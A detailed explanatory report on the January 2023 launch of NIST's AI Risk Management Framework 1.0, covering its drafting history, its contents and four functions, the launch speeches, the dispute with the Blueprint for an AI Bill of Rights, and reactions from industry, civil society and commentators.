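# The launch of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 on January 26, 2023

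## What NIST released and how the event ran

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) is a set of guidelines for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence (AI). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it on January 26, 2023, at a livestreamed event with speakers from the Commerce Department, the White House and Congress. The framework is voluntary. Organizations are not rewarded for adopting it or penalized for ignoring it, according to Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

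### NIST and its mandate

Lofgren (2023), at a congressional budget hearing, described NIST as a small agency in the Department of Commerce that works on measurement science, standards and technology. Congress founded it in 1901 because American measurement infrastructure lagged behind that of other nations, according to a statement in U.S. House of Representatives (2024) records. NIST can publish standards and test methods, but it is not a regulator and does not police companies that ignore them.

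The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to develop the framework. Congress passed the act as part of that year's defense authorization bill, and it became law on January 1, 2021. Within two years of that date, the NIST director "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, in collaboration with public and private organizations, according to the text on Lexaris, an online collection of laws. Because the statute specifies a voluntary framework, this clause gave NIST no authority to write binding rules. NIST launched the framework 25 days after the two-year mark.

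### The drafting, July 2021 to January 2023

NIST (2021) began work on the framework on July 29, 2021 with a request for information, a formal notice asking the public how organizations handle AI risk and what a framework for managing it might look like. The agency extended the deadline for responses from August 19 to September 15.

The first of three workshops followed on October 19–21, and more than 800 people joined on the opening day, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Workshop Attracts 800+* (2021). NIST's agenda (2021) covered the need the framework should meet on the first day, measuring trustworthiness on the second, and the structure of the document on the third. Panelists included staff of Microsoft, the AI company Anthropic, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Federal Reserve Board.

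NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), a page the agency has kept up to date, lists the remaining steps and their dates. NIST issued a concept paper on December 13, 2021, and a first draft in time for a second workshop on March 29 to 31, 2022. It released a second draft in August, ahead of the last workshop on October 18 and 19. FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022) reports that the second draft had a new section on the framework's audience and an explanation of how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software.

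In its press release for the launch, NIST reported about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organizations. In her published prepared remarks, NIST director Laurie Locascio used the 240 figure for everyone the agency heard from, including at workshops and in small meetings. The figure is therefore safer to read as a rough measure of reach than as an exact count of organizations that sent written comments.

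Speakers at the launch also gave different figures for how long the work had taken, apparently because they counted from different starting points. Graves (2023), in *Remarks by Hon. Don Graves, Deputy Secretary, US Department of Commerce*, said it had been 15 months "since we kicked off". Tabassi (2023), in *Closing Remarks at the AI RMF Launch*, said 18 months, and the press release gave the same figure. The launch came three days short of 18 months after the request for information, and 15 months and a week after the October workshop. Graves had given opening remarks at that workshop, which was titled "Kicking Off the NIST AI Risk Management Framework".

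### Risk and trustworthiness in the framework

The document has two parts and, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Unveils AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, 48 pages. The first part covers concepts. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but gives no formula for combining them. Consequences can be good or bad, so an organization that follows the framework looks for benefits to increase as well as harms to reduce.

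NIST also did not set a level of acceptable risk. Each organization sets its own risk tolerance, the risk it is ready to bear to reach its objectives, subject to applicable law. The whole document is advisory, but it is firmer where severe harm is already occurring or a system presents catastrophic risks. In those cases, NIST advises that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risk sufficiently.

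NIST treats AI systems as sociotechnical because their risks arise from the people who build, operate and live with them as well as from code and data. This view shapes the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI at the center of the framework's first part. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job consistently; safe; secure against attack and resilient to unexpected events; accountable and transparent to the people who deal with it; explainable and interpretable, so that users can learn how it works and what its output means; protective of privacy; and fair, which includes controlling harmful bias. Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics, since a system that gives wrong answers is not worth trusting even if it is private and secure. Accountability and transparency relate to all the others.

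### Locascio's example of medical diagnosis

At the launch, Locascio illustrated the list with an AI application that helps diagnose patients. In the version NIST published, the first requirement is that its results be valid and reliable. It must also be safe, which for Locascio covered psychological as well as physical harm. To be fair, its output must not favor one group over others. For privacy, the developers must protect the health records used to train the system and make sure that nobody can infer personal information from it by other means.

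A physician, a technician and a patient need different explanations of the same diagnosis, so the tool's makers should write each message for its audience. The tool should also withstand deliberate attacks. Finally, it has to be transparent and accountable, partly because a patient often cannot get a wrong diagnosis corrected without knowing how the system was involved. Locascio cautioned that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair. It is hard to tell which of these faults an opaque system has.

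Locascio added that meeting the requirements one at a time may not be enough, because "trade-offs are always involved." The prepared text gives no examples, but the framework gives several that also apply to the diagnostic tool. One is between predictive accuracy and interpretability. The model that finds the most tumors may be the one whose reasoning is hardest for a doctor to follow. Another is between privacy and accuracy when data are sparse. If a hospital has few records of patients from a small ethnic group, techniques that hide individual identities can make the tool less accurate, and if the errors fall mainly on that group, the tool also becomes less fair.

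Analysis can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST states in the framework that analysis cannot settle which side should take priority. That depends on the values at stake in the particular setting, and whoever decides should do so openly and give reasons.

### The four functions and profiles

The second part of the framework sets out a process for making and recording such decisions. NIST sorts the work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of which describe a condition an organization should bring about. The layout resembles that of NIST's earlier Cybersecurity Framework, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework* on its blog, Wiley Connect. The last column below takes the medical example further than Locascio did.

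| Function | Work it covers | Categories / subcategories | What it could mean for a diagnostic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and culture across the organization | 6 / 19 | Hospital executives take responsibility for decisions about the tool's risks |
| Map | The setting, purpose and likely effects of one system | 5 / 18 | Staff document who will use the tool, on which patients, and where its knowledge ends |
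| Measure | Testing and monitoring of the risks found | 4 / 22 | Testers compare error rates between groups of patients |
| Manage | Ranking the risks and responding to them | 4 / 13 | Named staff can switch the tool off if it departs from its intended use |

The Govern function applies throughout the other three functions. With governance in place, most users would start with Map, which should give them enough knowledge to make an initial decision about whether to build or deploy the system. After that, they can use the functions in any order. An organization may apply all 72 subcategories or only some, and NIST warns against treating them as a checklist.

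An organization or sector can adapt the framework to its needs by writing a profile. A use-case profile applies the framework's functions to one setting, such as hiring or fair housing, which are NIST's examples. An organization can also write one profile of how it manages AI risk now and another of how it wants to manage it, then use the gap between them to plan its work. Cross-sectoral profiles cover technologies common to many fields, such as large language models. NIST did not prescribe a template for any of these profiles.

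### The other documents of January 26

The most practical of the framework's several companions is the Playbook, an online document that suggests actions for each part of the four functions. The January version was a revised draft, although NIST's press release, which described the Playbook as released that day, could make it seem new. NIST had released a first version with the framework's second draft in August 2022. A spokesperson told FedScoop at the time that it covered two of the four functions; the January draft covered all four. NIST took comments on that draft until February 27 and published the first complete version on March 30, 2023.

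NIST also issued a Roadmap, a list of further research, standards and guidance that the framework needs, and a video explaining the framework. The last items were two crosswalks, tables that match parts of the framework to parts of other documents. *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (NIST, 2023), marked "DRAFT for comment", pairs the four functions with a forthcoming international standard on AI risk management. The other, also a draft, matches the seven characteristics to the terms of four policy documents: the OECD's recommendation on AI, the European Union's AI Act (then a proposal), a US executive order on federal use of AI, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had published the Blueprint, a non-binding list of five protections for the public, in October 2022.

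Two press reports confused the Playbook's timetable with the framework's. Nextgov wrote that NIST would accept comments on AI RMF 1.0 until February 27, but NIST's Playbook page made clear that the deadline applied to the Playbook. OODA Loop's *NIST Makes Available the Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* preserves the page's wording. Bloomberg Law's *New AI Framework Offers Guide on Bias, IP, Data Privacy Risks* (2023) reported that Locascio promised a revised framework within a few months and further revisions every six months, but in the prepared remarks that promise is about the Playbook. MeriTalk reported both points correctly.

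The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to adopt the framework, because either report could lead a reader to think version 1.0 was about to change. NIST had finished that version and planned to review it, with formal input from the AI community, by 2028. In July 2025 the White House AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a web edition of the text. NIST is now revising the framework.

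### The speakers and their order

NIST scheduled the event for 10:00 to 11:45 am Eastern Time and streamed it on its website with no registration required. Locascio, NIST's director and Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, opened it. Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves spoke next, followed by Alondra Nelson, Deputy Assistant to the President and OSTP's Principal Deputy Director for Science and Society.

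Two members of Congress followed, both from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees NIST. Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican and the committee's chairman, appeared in a recorded video. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), came in person. Two panels came next, one from business and one from civil society. Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, then closed the event. She had led the team that wrote the framework.

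This order comes from NIST's launch page (NIST, 2022), which the agency set up in December 2022 and updated after the event. Locascio mentions Nelson before Graves in her prepared welcome, but Nelson (2023), in *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson at the Launch*, thanks Graves "for kicking us off", which supports the launch page's order.

### The surviving record

NIST posted a recording of the event on the launch page, and it is the best source for what the speakers said. The texts of Locascio's, Graves's and Nelson's remarks are labeled "as prepared", so they are better evidence of the position each office wanted on record than of the exact words spoken. Graves's text refers to "extensive community involvement", while MeriTalk reported him saying "a massive amount of community involvement". NIST posted Tabassi's closing remarks four days later. The House Science Committee's *Lucas Congratulates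 NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) includes the full script of Lucas's video, although it introduces him as the committee's ranking member when he was its chairman.

Press reports are most useful for Lofgren and the panelists, whom they quote from the event, but their attributions need checking. Nextgov credits Lofgren with a sentence about the framework's "rights affirming approach" that appears almost word for word in Locascio's prepared remarks, so Nextgov probably misattributed it. OODA Loop, copying from Nextgov, then attributed a statement of Nelson's to Locascio. The written endorsements that NIST released the same day are a separate kind of evidence, because organizations wrote them for publication and did not deliver them at the event.

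## What the officials said about voluntary use

The AI RMF is voluntary, so the officials who spoke at the launch had to persuade their audience to use it. None of their published texts proposes making it compulsory. The officials gave different reasons for adopting the framework, and Graves spent most of his speech on whether it would change anything in practice.

### Locascio's case for a flexible framework

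Locascio called the framework "flexible, but structured and measurable" in the remarks NIST published. She said its flexibility leaves room for innovation and lets an organization of any size adapt the guidance, whether it is starting to manage AI risk or improving what it already does. In the framework, NIST says flexibility matters most where the effects of AI are hard to foresee and its uses are still changing.

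She argued for measurement on the grounds that "if you cannot measure something, you cannot improve it." In the framework, NIST is less confident about measurement and acknowledges that experts do not agree on robust ways to measure AI risk or trustworthiness. Metrics can be oversimplified or gamed, and laboratory results may differ from the risks of real use. A company that follows the Measure function will therefore have to choose many of its own measures, and its results may not be comparable with those of another company that also follows it.

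Locascio also said the framework would help the many organizations that have committed to AI principles "to convert those principles into practice." A company that has promised fair AI still has to decide who checks for bias, which groups to compare and what happens when a system fails the check. This is probably her best argument for voluntary use, because these organizations already want the result but lack a procedure. She offered the others public trust, which she expected to grow as companies managed their risks, and to drive innovation. That is a weaker incentive for any single company, because it pays for its own testing while its competitors may share in the trust.

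In return, she asked organizations to tell NIST how they used the framework, so that NIST could measure its effectiveness and revise it. She also asked for comments on the Playbook, examples of profiles, and help with the research listed in the Roadmap. She expected the wider community to do much of "the heavy lifting" on that research.

Locascio said that revisions of the Playbook every six months were "likely", "depending on contributions by others." The framework's opening pages make a firmer commitment that NIST will review and integrate comments on the Playbook twice a year. Locascio also promised an online Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center in spring 2023. MeriTalk reported that the center would hold NIST's documents and highlight organizations using the framework, which would give adopters some publicity.

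### Graves's six questions

Graves said the framework's true value would depend on "its actual use and whether it changes processes and culture." The second condition is harder to meet. A company could write a document for each of the 72 subcategories and go on building the same products in the same way. He put six questions to the audience and asked for feedback:

1. Are the framework and its companion documents clear and complete enough to make a material difference to how organizations manage AI risk?
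2. How readily will smaller companies put it into practice, what will they find hardest, and what would make them more likely to try?
3. How helpful will it be, and how widely will people use it across an enterprise, from technical staff and supply-chain partners to senior executives?
4. Will it help to "level-set" the global market for AI products, for example for companies that want to do business in the EU?
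5. Will standards, guidelines and practices in the United States and abroad incorporate it?
6. Will the framework and its use lead to more trustworthy and responsible AI?

Locascio had just told the same audience that an organization of any size could adapt the framework. Graves had reason to treat that as unsettled. A large bank has staff whose job is to manage risk, while at a company of ten people the engineers who build the product would also have to manage risk. NIST lets users choose which subcategories to apply, but a small company needs some expertise to choose well.

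The EU's AI Act was then a proposal for binding law. Once it applied, American exporters would have to comply with it whether or not they followed NIST's guidance. The framework could help them only where the same work, such as documenting how a system was tested, was useful for both. NIST's draft crosswalk to the proposed act made a start by matching some of the vocabulary, but shared terms do not establish that a company has met a legal requirement.

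### How NIST planned to measure the framework's effectiveness

Graves called the sixth question the key one and welcomed the framework's short section on effectiveness, part of which he read aloud, according to his text. In that section, NIST encourages organizations to check periodically whether the framework has improved their ability to manage AI risks, including their policies, practices, measurements and expected outcomes. NIST said it would work with others on metrics, methods and goals for evaluating the framework and share the results broadly. Its evaluations would include ways to measure "bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems."

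The section then lists nine benefits that users can expect. They include clearer documentation, explicit procedures for deciding whether to deploy a system, better sharing of information about common pitfalls, and more capacity for testing. All nine concern what organizations know and how they work, rather than changes in an AI system itself, such as a lower error rate for one group of patients. NIST evidently expects better procedures to produce better systems, but a hospital could document every decision about a diagnostic tool and still use one that misses tumors.

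Testing that expectation would require comparing similar systems built with and without the framework, or one organization's systems before and after adopting it. NIST did not set a method or date for such a study in version 1.0, beyond the general review due by 2028. Voluntary use makes the comparison harder because adopters do not have to report their results. The companies that adopt the framework may also be the ones that were already careful, in which case their systems would look better even if the framework had no effect.

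### Nelson on people and rights

The word "voluntary" does not appear in Nelson's prepared text, which the White House published. She said that many of the businesses and engineers building these technologies "want to do the right thing" and that the framework gives them practical guidance. She presented this guidance as one tool among several that did not remove the need for law. Policymakers also needed support in shaping laws and regulations, she said, and she reminded the audience that President Biden had called on Congress that month to pass bipartisan legislation.

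Nelson spent longest on the framework's sociotechnical approach, which she said helped set it apart. She said that algorithms draw on the personal data of billions of people, yet developers too often make these tools without the input or consent of the people whose lives they will affect. For software that screens job applicants, an engineer can confirm that the same application gets the same score every time, but that test does not show whether the software learned from biased hiring decisions or whether a rejected applicant can find out what happened.

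She praised NIST for seeking information from communities "who have long been an afterthought". A company that takes this approach has to do technical testing and also find out how its system affects people outside the company. A voluntary framework gives those people no way to require this.

Earlier in the speech, Nelson had called the AI RMF and her own office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights "complementary frameworks". The AI RMF deals with a wide variety of risks, while the Blueprint sets out practices for "one critical category of risks", those that automated systems pose to the rights of the American public. She said OSTP had given extensive input on the framework and NIST "was at the table" when OSTP wrote the Blueprint. Mark Latonero, a former member of Tabassi's team, was by then at OSTP as deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office.

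### The Lucas–Comer letter

Nelson's text does not mention a complaint her office had received a week earlier. Two House chairmen, Lucas and James Comer, had written to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, to complain that the documents conflicted. Comer, a Kentucky Republican, chaired the Committee on Oversight and Accountability.

Press reports disagree about the letter's date and, in one case, its addressee. Edwards (2023), in *House Lawmakers Present List of Questions to OSTP*, dates it January 19. That was a Thursday, and Inside Cybersecurity's *House GOP committee leaders press White House on potential policy conflicts* refers to a "Thursday letter." The House Science Committee's *Press Releases* page lists the announcement under January 20, which is probably why MeriTalk gave that date. Bloomberg Law also gave January 20 and reported that the chairmen wrote to President Biden, but the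 other reports that name an addressee say it was OSTP or Prabhakar.

The chairmen's staff had spoken with OSTP by telephone in December 2022, according to *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin. The letter followed up with 17 questions and requested answers by January 31. Lucas and Comer asked what OSTP's policy goals were and whether it had coordinated with NIST and the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Edwards reported that they also asked whether OSTP meant to promote the Blueprint as a model for federal, state and local governments.

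Their main concern was that the Blueprint and OSTP's later statements were sending "conflicting messages about U.S. federal AI policy." MeriTalk also quotes them as writing that the Blueprint conflicts with the framework "in numerous instances", including on the definition of AI and the principles of trustworthiness. OK Energy Today's *Rep. Lucas charges White House with ignoring congressional AI standards* (2023) prints the same sentence without quotation marks, so the wording may come from the committee's press release.

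The definitions differ. NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for given objectives. The Blueprint uses the term "automated system", which covers any software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, aid decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with people. A program that only records when employees enter a building would seem to fall under the Blueprint's definition, since it collects data, but not under NIST's. FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework* compared the two definitions but made two errors. It gave the Blueprint's term as "autonomous systems", and its version of NIST's definition refers to "human-defined objectives", where the published framework has only "objectives".

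The Blueprint's principles differ less from NIST's than the complaint suggests. The Blueprint lists five: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The first four overlap with NIST's seven characteristics, and NIST's draft crosswalk matched terms between the documents. The fifth has no obvious counterpart among the seven, and only NIST's list has a heading for security against attack. These differences arise partly because the Blueprint starts from the protections a person should have, while the framework starts from the work an organization should do.

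Lucas and Comer also objected to OSTP's process. They wrote that OSTP had collected input for a year, while NIST's process was longer and "much more rigorous, transparent, and open", with workshops and several public drafts. This objection is easier to support than the one about principles, because Nelson's account of OSTP's consultation mentions listening sessions, meetings and a formal request for information, but no public drafts.

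Nicole Foster, who directed AI policy at Amazon Web Services, told FedScoop that the NIST framework and the Blueprint "don't even define things the same way." She was unsure this mattered much while both were non-binding, but said definitions really matter once a text creates legal requirements or liability. An unnamed expert on AI regulation was more worried, saying that the Blueprint does not distinguish the originators of an AI system from the companies that deploy it, and that such vagueness could keep some companies from releasing new technology.

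The committee wanted the White House to choose between the two documents. The day before the launch, the committee's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, told FedScoop she hoped for "a clear message" that the NIST framework was the tool for American industry and government. In her speech, Nelson instead endorsed both.

### The Chamber of Commerce's complaint and OSTP's reply

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), the country's largest business lobby, had criticized the Blueprint before Congress did. It wrote to Prabhakar on October 11, 2022, within days of the Blueprint's release. Like the chairmen, the Chamber complained about OSTP's process, noting that the only formal request for information had concerned biometrics, the use of physical traits to identify or assess people. It also said the definition of "automated system" was too broad.

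The Chamber alone raised the other two objections. It thought the Blueprint confused data privacy with AI, and it called the proposal to give independent evaluators, including journalists, unfiltered access to systems "pointless" while no standards existed for auditing AI. The letter does not mention NIST's framework, so it is evidence of discontent with the Blueprint, not of a conflict between the two documents. But its point about auditing applies to both, since NIST also acknowledged that reliable measures were lacking.

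Prabhakar's answer to Lucas and Comer became public in the summer of 2023, in FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. FedScoop dated the answer only to "a few months" earlier, which suggests that OSTP missed the January 31 deadline. "These documents are not contradictory," Prabhakar wrote. She argued that the Blueprint could not contradict NIST's definition of AI because it does not define AI and deals with the broader set of automated systems. She added that both documents call for measures to protect intellectual property when evaluators get access to a system, and that NIST and OSTP had worked closely with each other and with industry and civil society.

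Her point about definitions is correct but limited. Two documents can cover different sets of systems without contradicting each other, just as a law on vehicles can coexist with a law on trucks. But a company with a simple scoring program still has to work out whether one document, both or neither applies to it. Lucas maintained this practical objection in a statement to FedScoop, saying that any discrepancies "can create confusion for industry" and so slow the development of trustworthy AI.

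### Lucas and Lofgren

Lucas's recorded message for the launch did not raise the dispute or mention the Blueprint, according to the script the House Science Committee released. He presented the framework as a way for the United States to lead the world in trustworthy AI, and said that using it would reduce risks and "bolster U.S. competitiveness". He argued that organizations would find the voluntary practices useful because NIST had developed them from the bottom up with government, universities and industry. He also thanked NIST for continuing to be "industry's laboratory".

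Locascio recommended the framework for its contents, whereas Lucas relied on who had helped to write it. Companies may well find guidance more workable if they have commented on the drafts. But a skeptic could ask whether that involvement let industry soften the guidance, a possibility Lucas did not raise.

Press reports include only short quotations from Lofgren's speech, so her support is harder to describe in detail. According to MeriTalk, she said that NIST "has respect across the government, across the aisle, across the country" and congratulated the agency on following through on what Congress had asked. She also said the pace of change had picked up. "It's up to us to make sure we don't impede the development of technology," she continued, "but we put some guardrails up so technology doesn't damage us."

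Both members praised the framework, with different emphases. Unlike a road guardrail, which protects drivers whether or not they asked for it, voluntary guidance protects people only from the companies that follow it. It is unclear from the quotations whether Lofgren meant that the framework was enough of a guardrail for the time being, or that Congress, the most likely meaning of "us", would have to add binding ones.

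### Tabassi's call for tests and standards

Tabassi ended the event by discussing the work that would make the framework usable. She repeated Locascio's line about measurement almost word for word, then qualified it by saying that privacy, interpretability, safety and bias "involve human judgment and cannot be reduced to a single threshold or metric." She concluded that NIST and others would have to think differently about measurement and bring sociotechnical characteristics into standards.

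She asked the audience to help build "test beds, benchmarks, and standards". A test bed is a controlled setting for trying out a system, and a benchmark is a common test for comparing systems. Such tools would ease a problem Locascio had left open, which was that companies could each measure risk in their own way. They could also create some commercial pressure to use the voluntary framework. If hospitals had a trusted benchmark for diagnostic tools, they could ask every supplier for its results, and a supplier that had never measured its product's errors would have to explain why.

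## How industry, civil society and commentators received it

Most published reactions to the framework were favorable, although several supporters agreed with critics that organizations would need more specific help. Commentators disagreed mainly over whether voluntary guidance would change what companies do. Many of them had helped NIST with the drafts or stood to gain if companies used the framework, which affects how much weight their opinions deserve.

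### The panels at the launch

NIST's launch page does not list the members of the two panels. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Locascio led a discussion with Jordan Crenshaw, a vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that defends civil rights and civil liberties in digital life.

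Crenshaw praised the framework's flexibility. Because it was voluntary, he said, small businesses could adopt more of it as they grew without fearing regulatory penalties. This partly answered Graves's question about smaller companies but did not address their shortage of staff. In a June letter to two senators, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) recalled that it had promised at the event to teach small businesses and its state and local chambers about the framework.

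The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had called for such a framework in 2020, supported the act that required it, and answered all four of NIST's requests for comments. In March 2023 it also called for a "risk-based regulatory framework", a departure from its usual stance against regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Calls for AI Regulation* (2023). A commission that the Chamber had set up recommended the AI RMF for lower-risk uses, as a supplement to rules and standards.

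Givens called the framework "a good start" and said guidance would have to become much more specific before people could "see themselves" in it. Her example was software that screens job applicants, where she saw real risks of discrimination and of tools unfit for their purpose. Everyone involved has to understand what such a tool can and cannot do, because a vendor may design it for one kind of job and an employer may use it for another. Version 1.0 had no profile for hiring.

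In her June 2023 *Remarks of Alexandra Givens before the National AI Advisory Committee*, Givens (2023) also asked the committee to endorse the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and press the White House to make its values formal policy across the administration. She considered those values "closely aligned" with NIST's elements of trustworthy AI, whereas Lucas and Comer had complained of a conflict.

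The third known panelist was Navrina Singh, chief executive of Credo AI, which helps other companies govern their AI systems. Nextgov quotes her as saying that most of her customers wanted a way to build capacity for responsible AI, which she thought the Govern function handled well. Their next step was to apply Map, Measure and Manage to their own uses. This order is plausible because a company can write a policy and appoint a responsible executive before it knows how to test a particular system.

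However, Singh's customers had already sought help with responsible AI, so they may not be typical of companies in general. Credo AI also had a commercial interest in the difficulty she described. In February it advertised a webinar on adopting the framework, *AI Risk Management 101* (2023), with Tabassi among the speakers. Singh sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee.

### The statements on NIST's Perspectives page

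NIST collected 22 written statements about the framework on its Perspectives page, from 20 organizations and one professor, David Danks of the University of California, San Diego. Workday, a business software company, contributed two. The 22 fall into three groups, but the boundaries are rough because many statements combine praise with a general promise to help.

| Content of the statement | Number | Authors |
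|---|---|---|
| Describes a specific use or plan | 4 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), National Fair Housing Alliance, Credo AI, Workday (later statement) |
| Says existing practice or guidance already matches the framework | 4 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, BSA (a software trade group) |
| Offers praise or general support | 14 | Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Bipartisan Policy Center, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, CTIA (a wireless trade group), EqualAI, Federation of American Scientists, Future of Life Institute, IBM, Information Technology Industry Council, National Science Foundation, Partnership on AI, Special Competitive Studies Project, David Danks, Workday (launch statement) |

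The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, said it had used ideas from drafts of the framework to develop its own method for auditing AI systems and planned to update that method with version 1.0. It applies the method to housing and lending systems, such as those for credit scoring and tenant screening.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, planned to write guidance on customizing profiles. The guidance would identify the features that should shape a profile, such as the sector or the maturity of the technology. CSET was also building a database of AI incidents, which organizations could search for weaknesses that their profiles should address.

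Google wrote that its governance program was "aligned with the AI RMF approach." Microsoft singled out impact assessments and testing, which it said it was already putting into practice through its Responsible AI Standard. These statements suggest that large developers were comfortable with the framework. They are weak evidence that it would lead to change, which was Graves's test of its value, because a company whose practice already matches the guidance has little reason to change.

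Much of the general praise was for how NIST had worked. The Chamber called NIST's open process a template for the rest of the federal government, an implied criticism of OSTP given the Chamber's complaints about that office. A few commenters also pointed to unfinished work. Google and Amazon Web Services both looked forward to better benchmarks. Yll Bajraktari, head of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, wrote that the next step was "even more crucial", because others now had to help NIST develop use cases and fill its resource center.

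The page of 22 statements is a poor measure of opinion because NIST decided what to publish there and says in its introduction that the framework's success "depends upon its widespread use". None of the statements is critical of the framework, and one is from another federal agency, the National Science Foundation.

Many of those who wrote about the framework had also taken part in drafting it. NIST's agenda for the March 2022 workshop lists Danks and people from nine of the organizations, including IBM, BSA and the Partnership on AI, as speakers or moderators. Singh moderated the panel on the Measure function, and Natasha Crampton, who signed Microsoft's statement, spoke on Govern. These participants knew the text well enough to judge it better than most, but they also had reason to want it to succeed.

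The page includes more than launch-day reactions. NIST created it three days before the event and updated it as late as September 14, 2023. Workday's first statement refers to "today's launch", while its second has the company's chief technology officer describing what Workday has found in using the framework.

### The Future of Life Institute on incentives

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote both a short statement for NIST's page and a longer one of its own. In the short version it hoped that organizations would consider the long-term implications of AI, and warned that failure to do so could have "existential effects". In the longer version, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST’s AI RMF* (2023), it left out that warning and asked why companies would use the framework at all. In a perfect world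 they would spend money on reducing AI risks unprompted, it wrote, but "in reality, incentives are needed". It proposed four:

- Prestigious AI conferences could require researchers to comply with the framework when they submit work.
- Insurers could offer coverage benefits to organizations that evaluate AI risks with the framework or something similar.
- Local, state or federal government could favor suppliers that demonstrate compliance.
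- Consumers could think better of organizations that publicly commit resources to the framework.

The last proposal resembles the public trust that Locascio had offered companies, and it may be just as weak, since few customers can tell how carefully a company tests its software. Insurance and procurement would be stronger because money would depend on them. But someone would have to decide what compliance means, because users can pick their subcategories, and two suppliers could claim to follow the framework after doing very different amounts of work.

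The institute had taken part in the drafting and praised the framework as "a global public good". It also had a doubt about motivation, which the statement on NIST's page did not mention.

### Calls for binding rules and more detail

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had commented on two drafts and credited NIST with adding mention of risks to racial equity and to people affected by automated decisions. In its launch-day post, *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), EPIC said it expected the guidance to improve business practices "for most", but repeated its call for regulation or legislation to require more accountable systems. Its argument would apply even if the text had no flaws, because companies are free to ignore the framework.

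The World Privacy Forum, another privacy group, was more positive. Its *NIST releases milestone AI Risk Management Framework to foster trustworthy AI ecosystems* welcomed the framework as robust and predicted that it would help harmonize basic definitions within the United States and across jurisdictions. The group had helped draft the OECD's guidelines on AI, which NIST had worked to connect with its framework, so it was partly welcoming agreement with its own earlier work.

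Some professionals doubted that the framework was practical. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who specializes in AI regulation, told VentureBeat that it was "so high-level and generic" that it was only a starting point for thinking about the risks of a specific product. He argued that AI applications and their risks differ too much for one document to cover them all. CSET took nearly the opposite view, writing in its statement to NIST that the framework had enough detail to serve as a foundation for customized approaches. Both accepted that each organization would have to do much of the work itself, but they differed over how much the shared framework would help.

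Kjell Carlsson of Domino Data Lab, which sells software to data science teams, told VentureBeat that many organizations would be tempted to have risk managers with no AI experience impose the framework from above. He said this could create "a false sense of security", waste effort and discourage innovation. He preferred to let data science teams develop and improve their own practices.

In *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), Jessica Newman, who directed an AI security program at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for starting with management because technical testing is not sufficient without a strong governance structure. If a data scientist finds that a hiring tool rejects too many older applicants, for example, somebody needs the authority to delay its release. Carlsson's warning still applies to a company that creates this authority but neglects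 the testing. Wiley Rein noted that NIST advises organizations to give the work to diverse, multidisciplinary teams, which would address Carlsson's concern if companies followed the advice.

Newman also pointed out that NIST did not explicitly explain how the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI relate to the rest of the risk management process. Like Credo AI, her center praised the framework and offered a supplement to it, in this case a research paper published the same day. The paper names 150 more detailed properties and links them to the relevant subcategories.

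### The test publishers' objections

The most detailed objections came from the Association of Test Publishers, a trade group for companies that make educational and professional tests. The association's *ATP at Odds with the National Institute of Standards and Technology* summarizes a memorandum in which its general counsel, Alan Thiemann, compared version 1.0 with the comments the association had sent NIST in March 2022. He concluded that NIST had not adopted most of what the association wanted.

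His first complaint was about structure. He wrote that NIST's earlier Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework were organized around specific controls (safeguards that a company can check off), while the AI RMF left users to fill in the gaps from other guidelines. A company that used all three would struggle to combine them. But Newman wrote that the AI RMF's structure mirrors the earlier frameworks.

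Each was partly right. All three frameworks have functions, categories and subcategories. But Brookings' *NIST's AI Risk Management Framework plants a flag in the AI debate* (2023) explains that NIST had previously added references and implementation tiers, and left them out of the AI RMF. The Playbook supplies some of that detail separately. Thiemann conceded that the subcategories seemed to work much like controls, although Reva Schwartz, a NIST scientist, repeated the agency's warning at a bar association webinar that the framework was "not a checklist", according to Appel in *NIST framework might help organizations prepare for AI regulations*.

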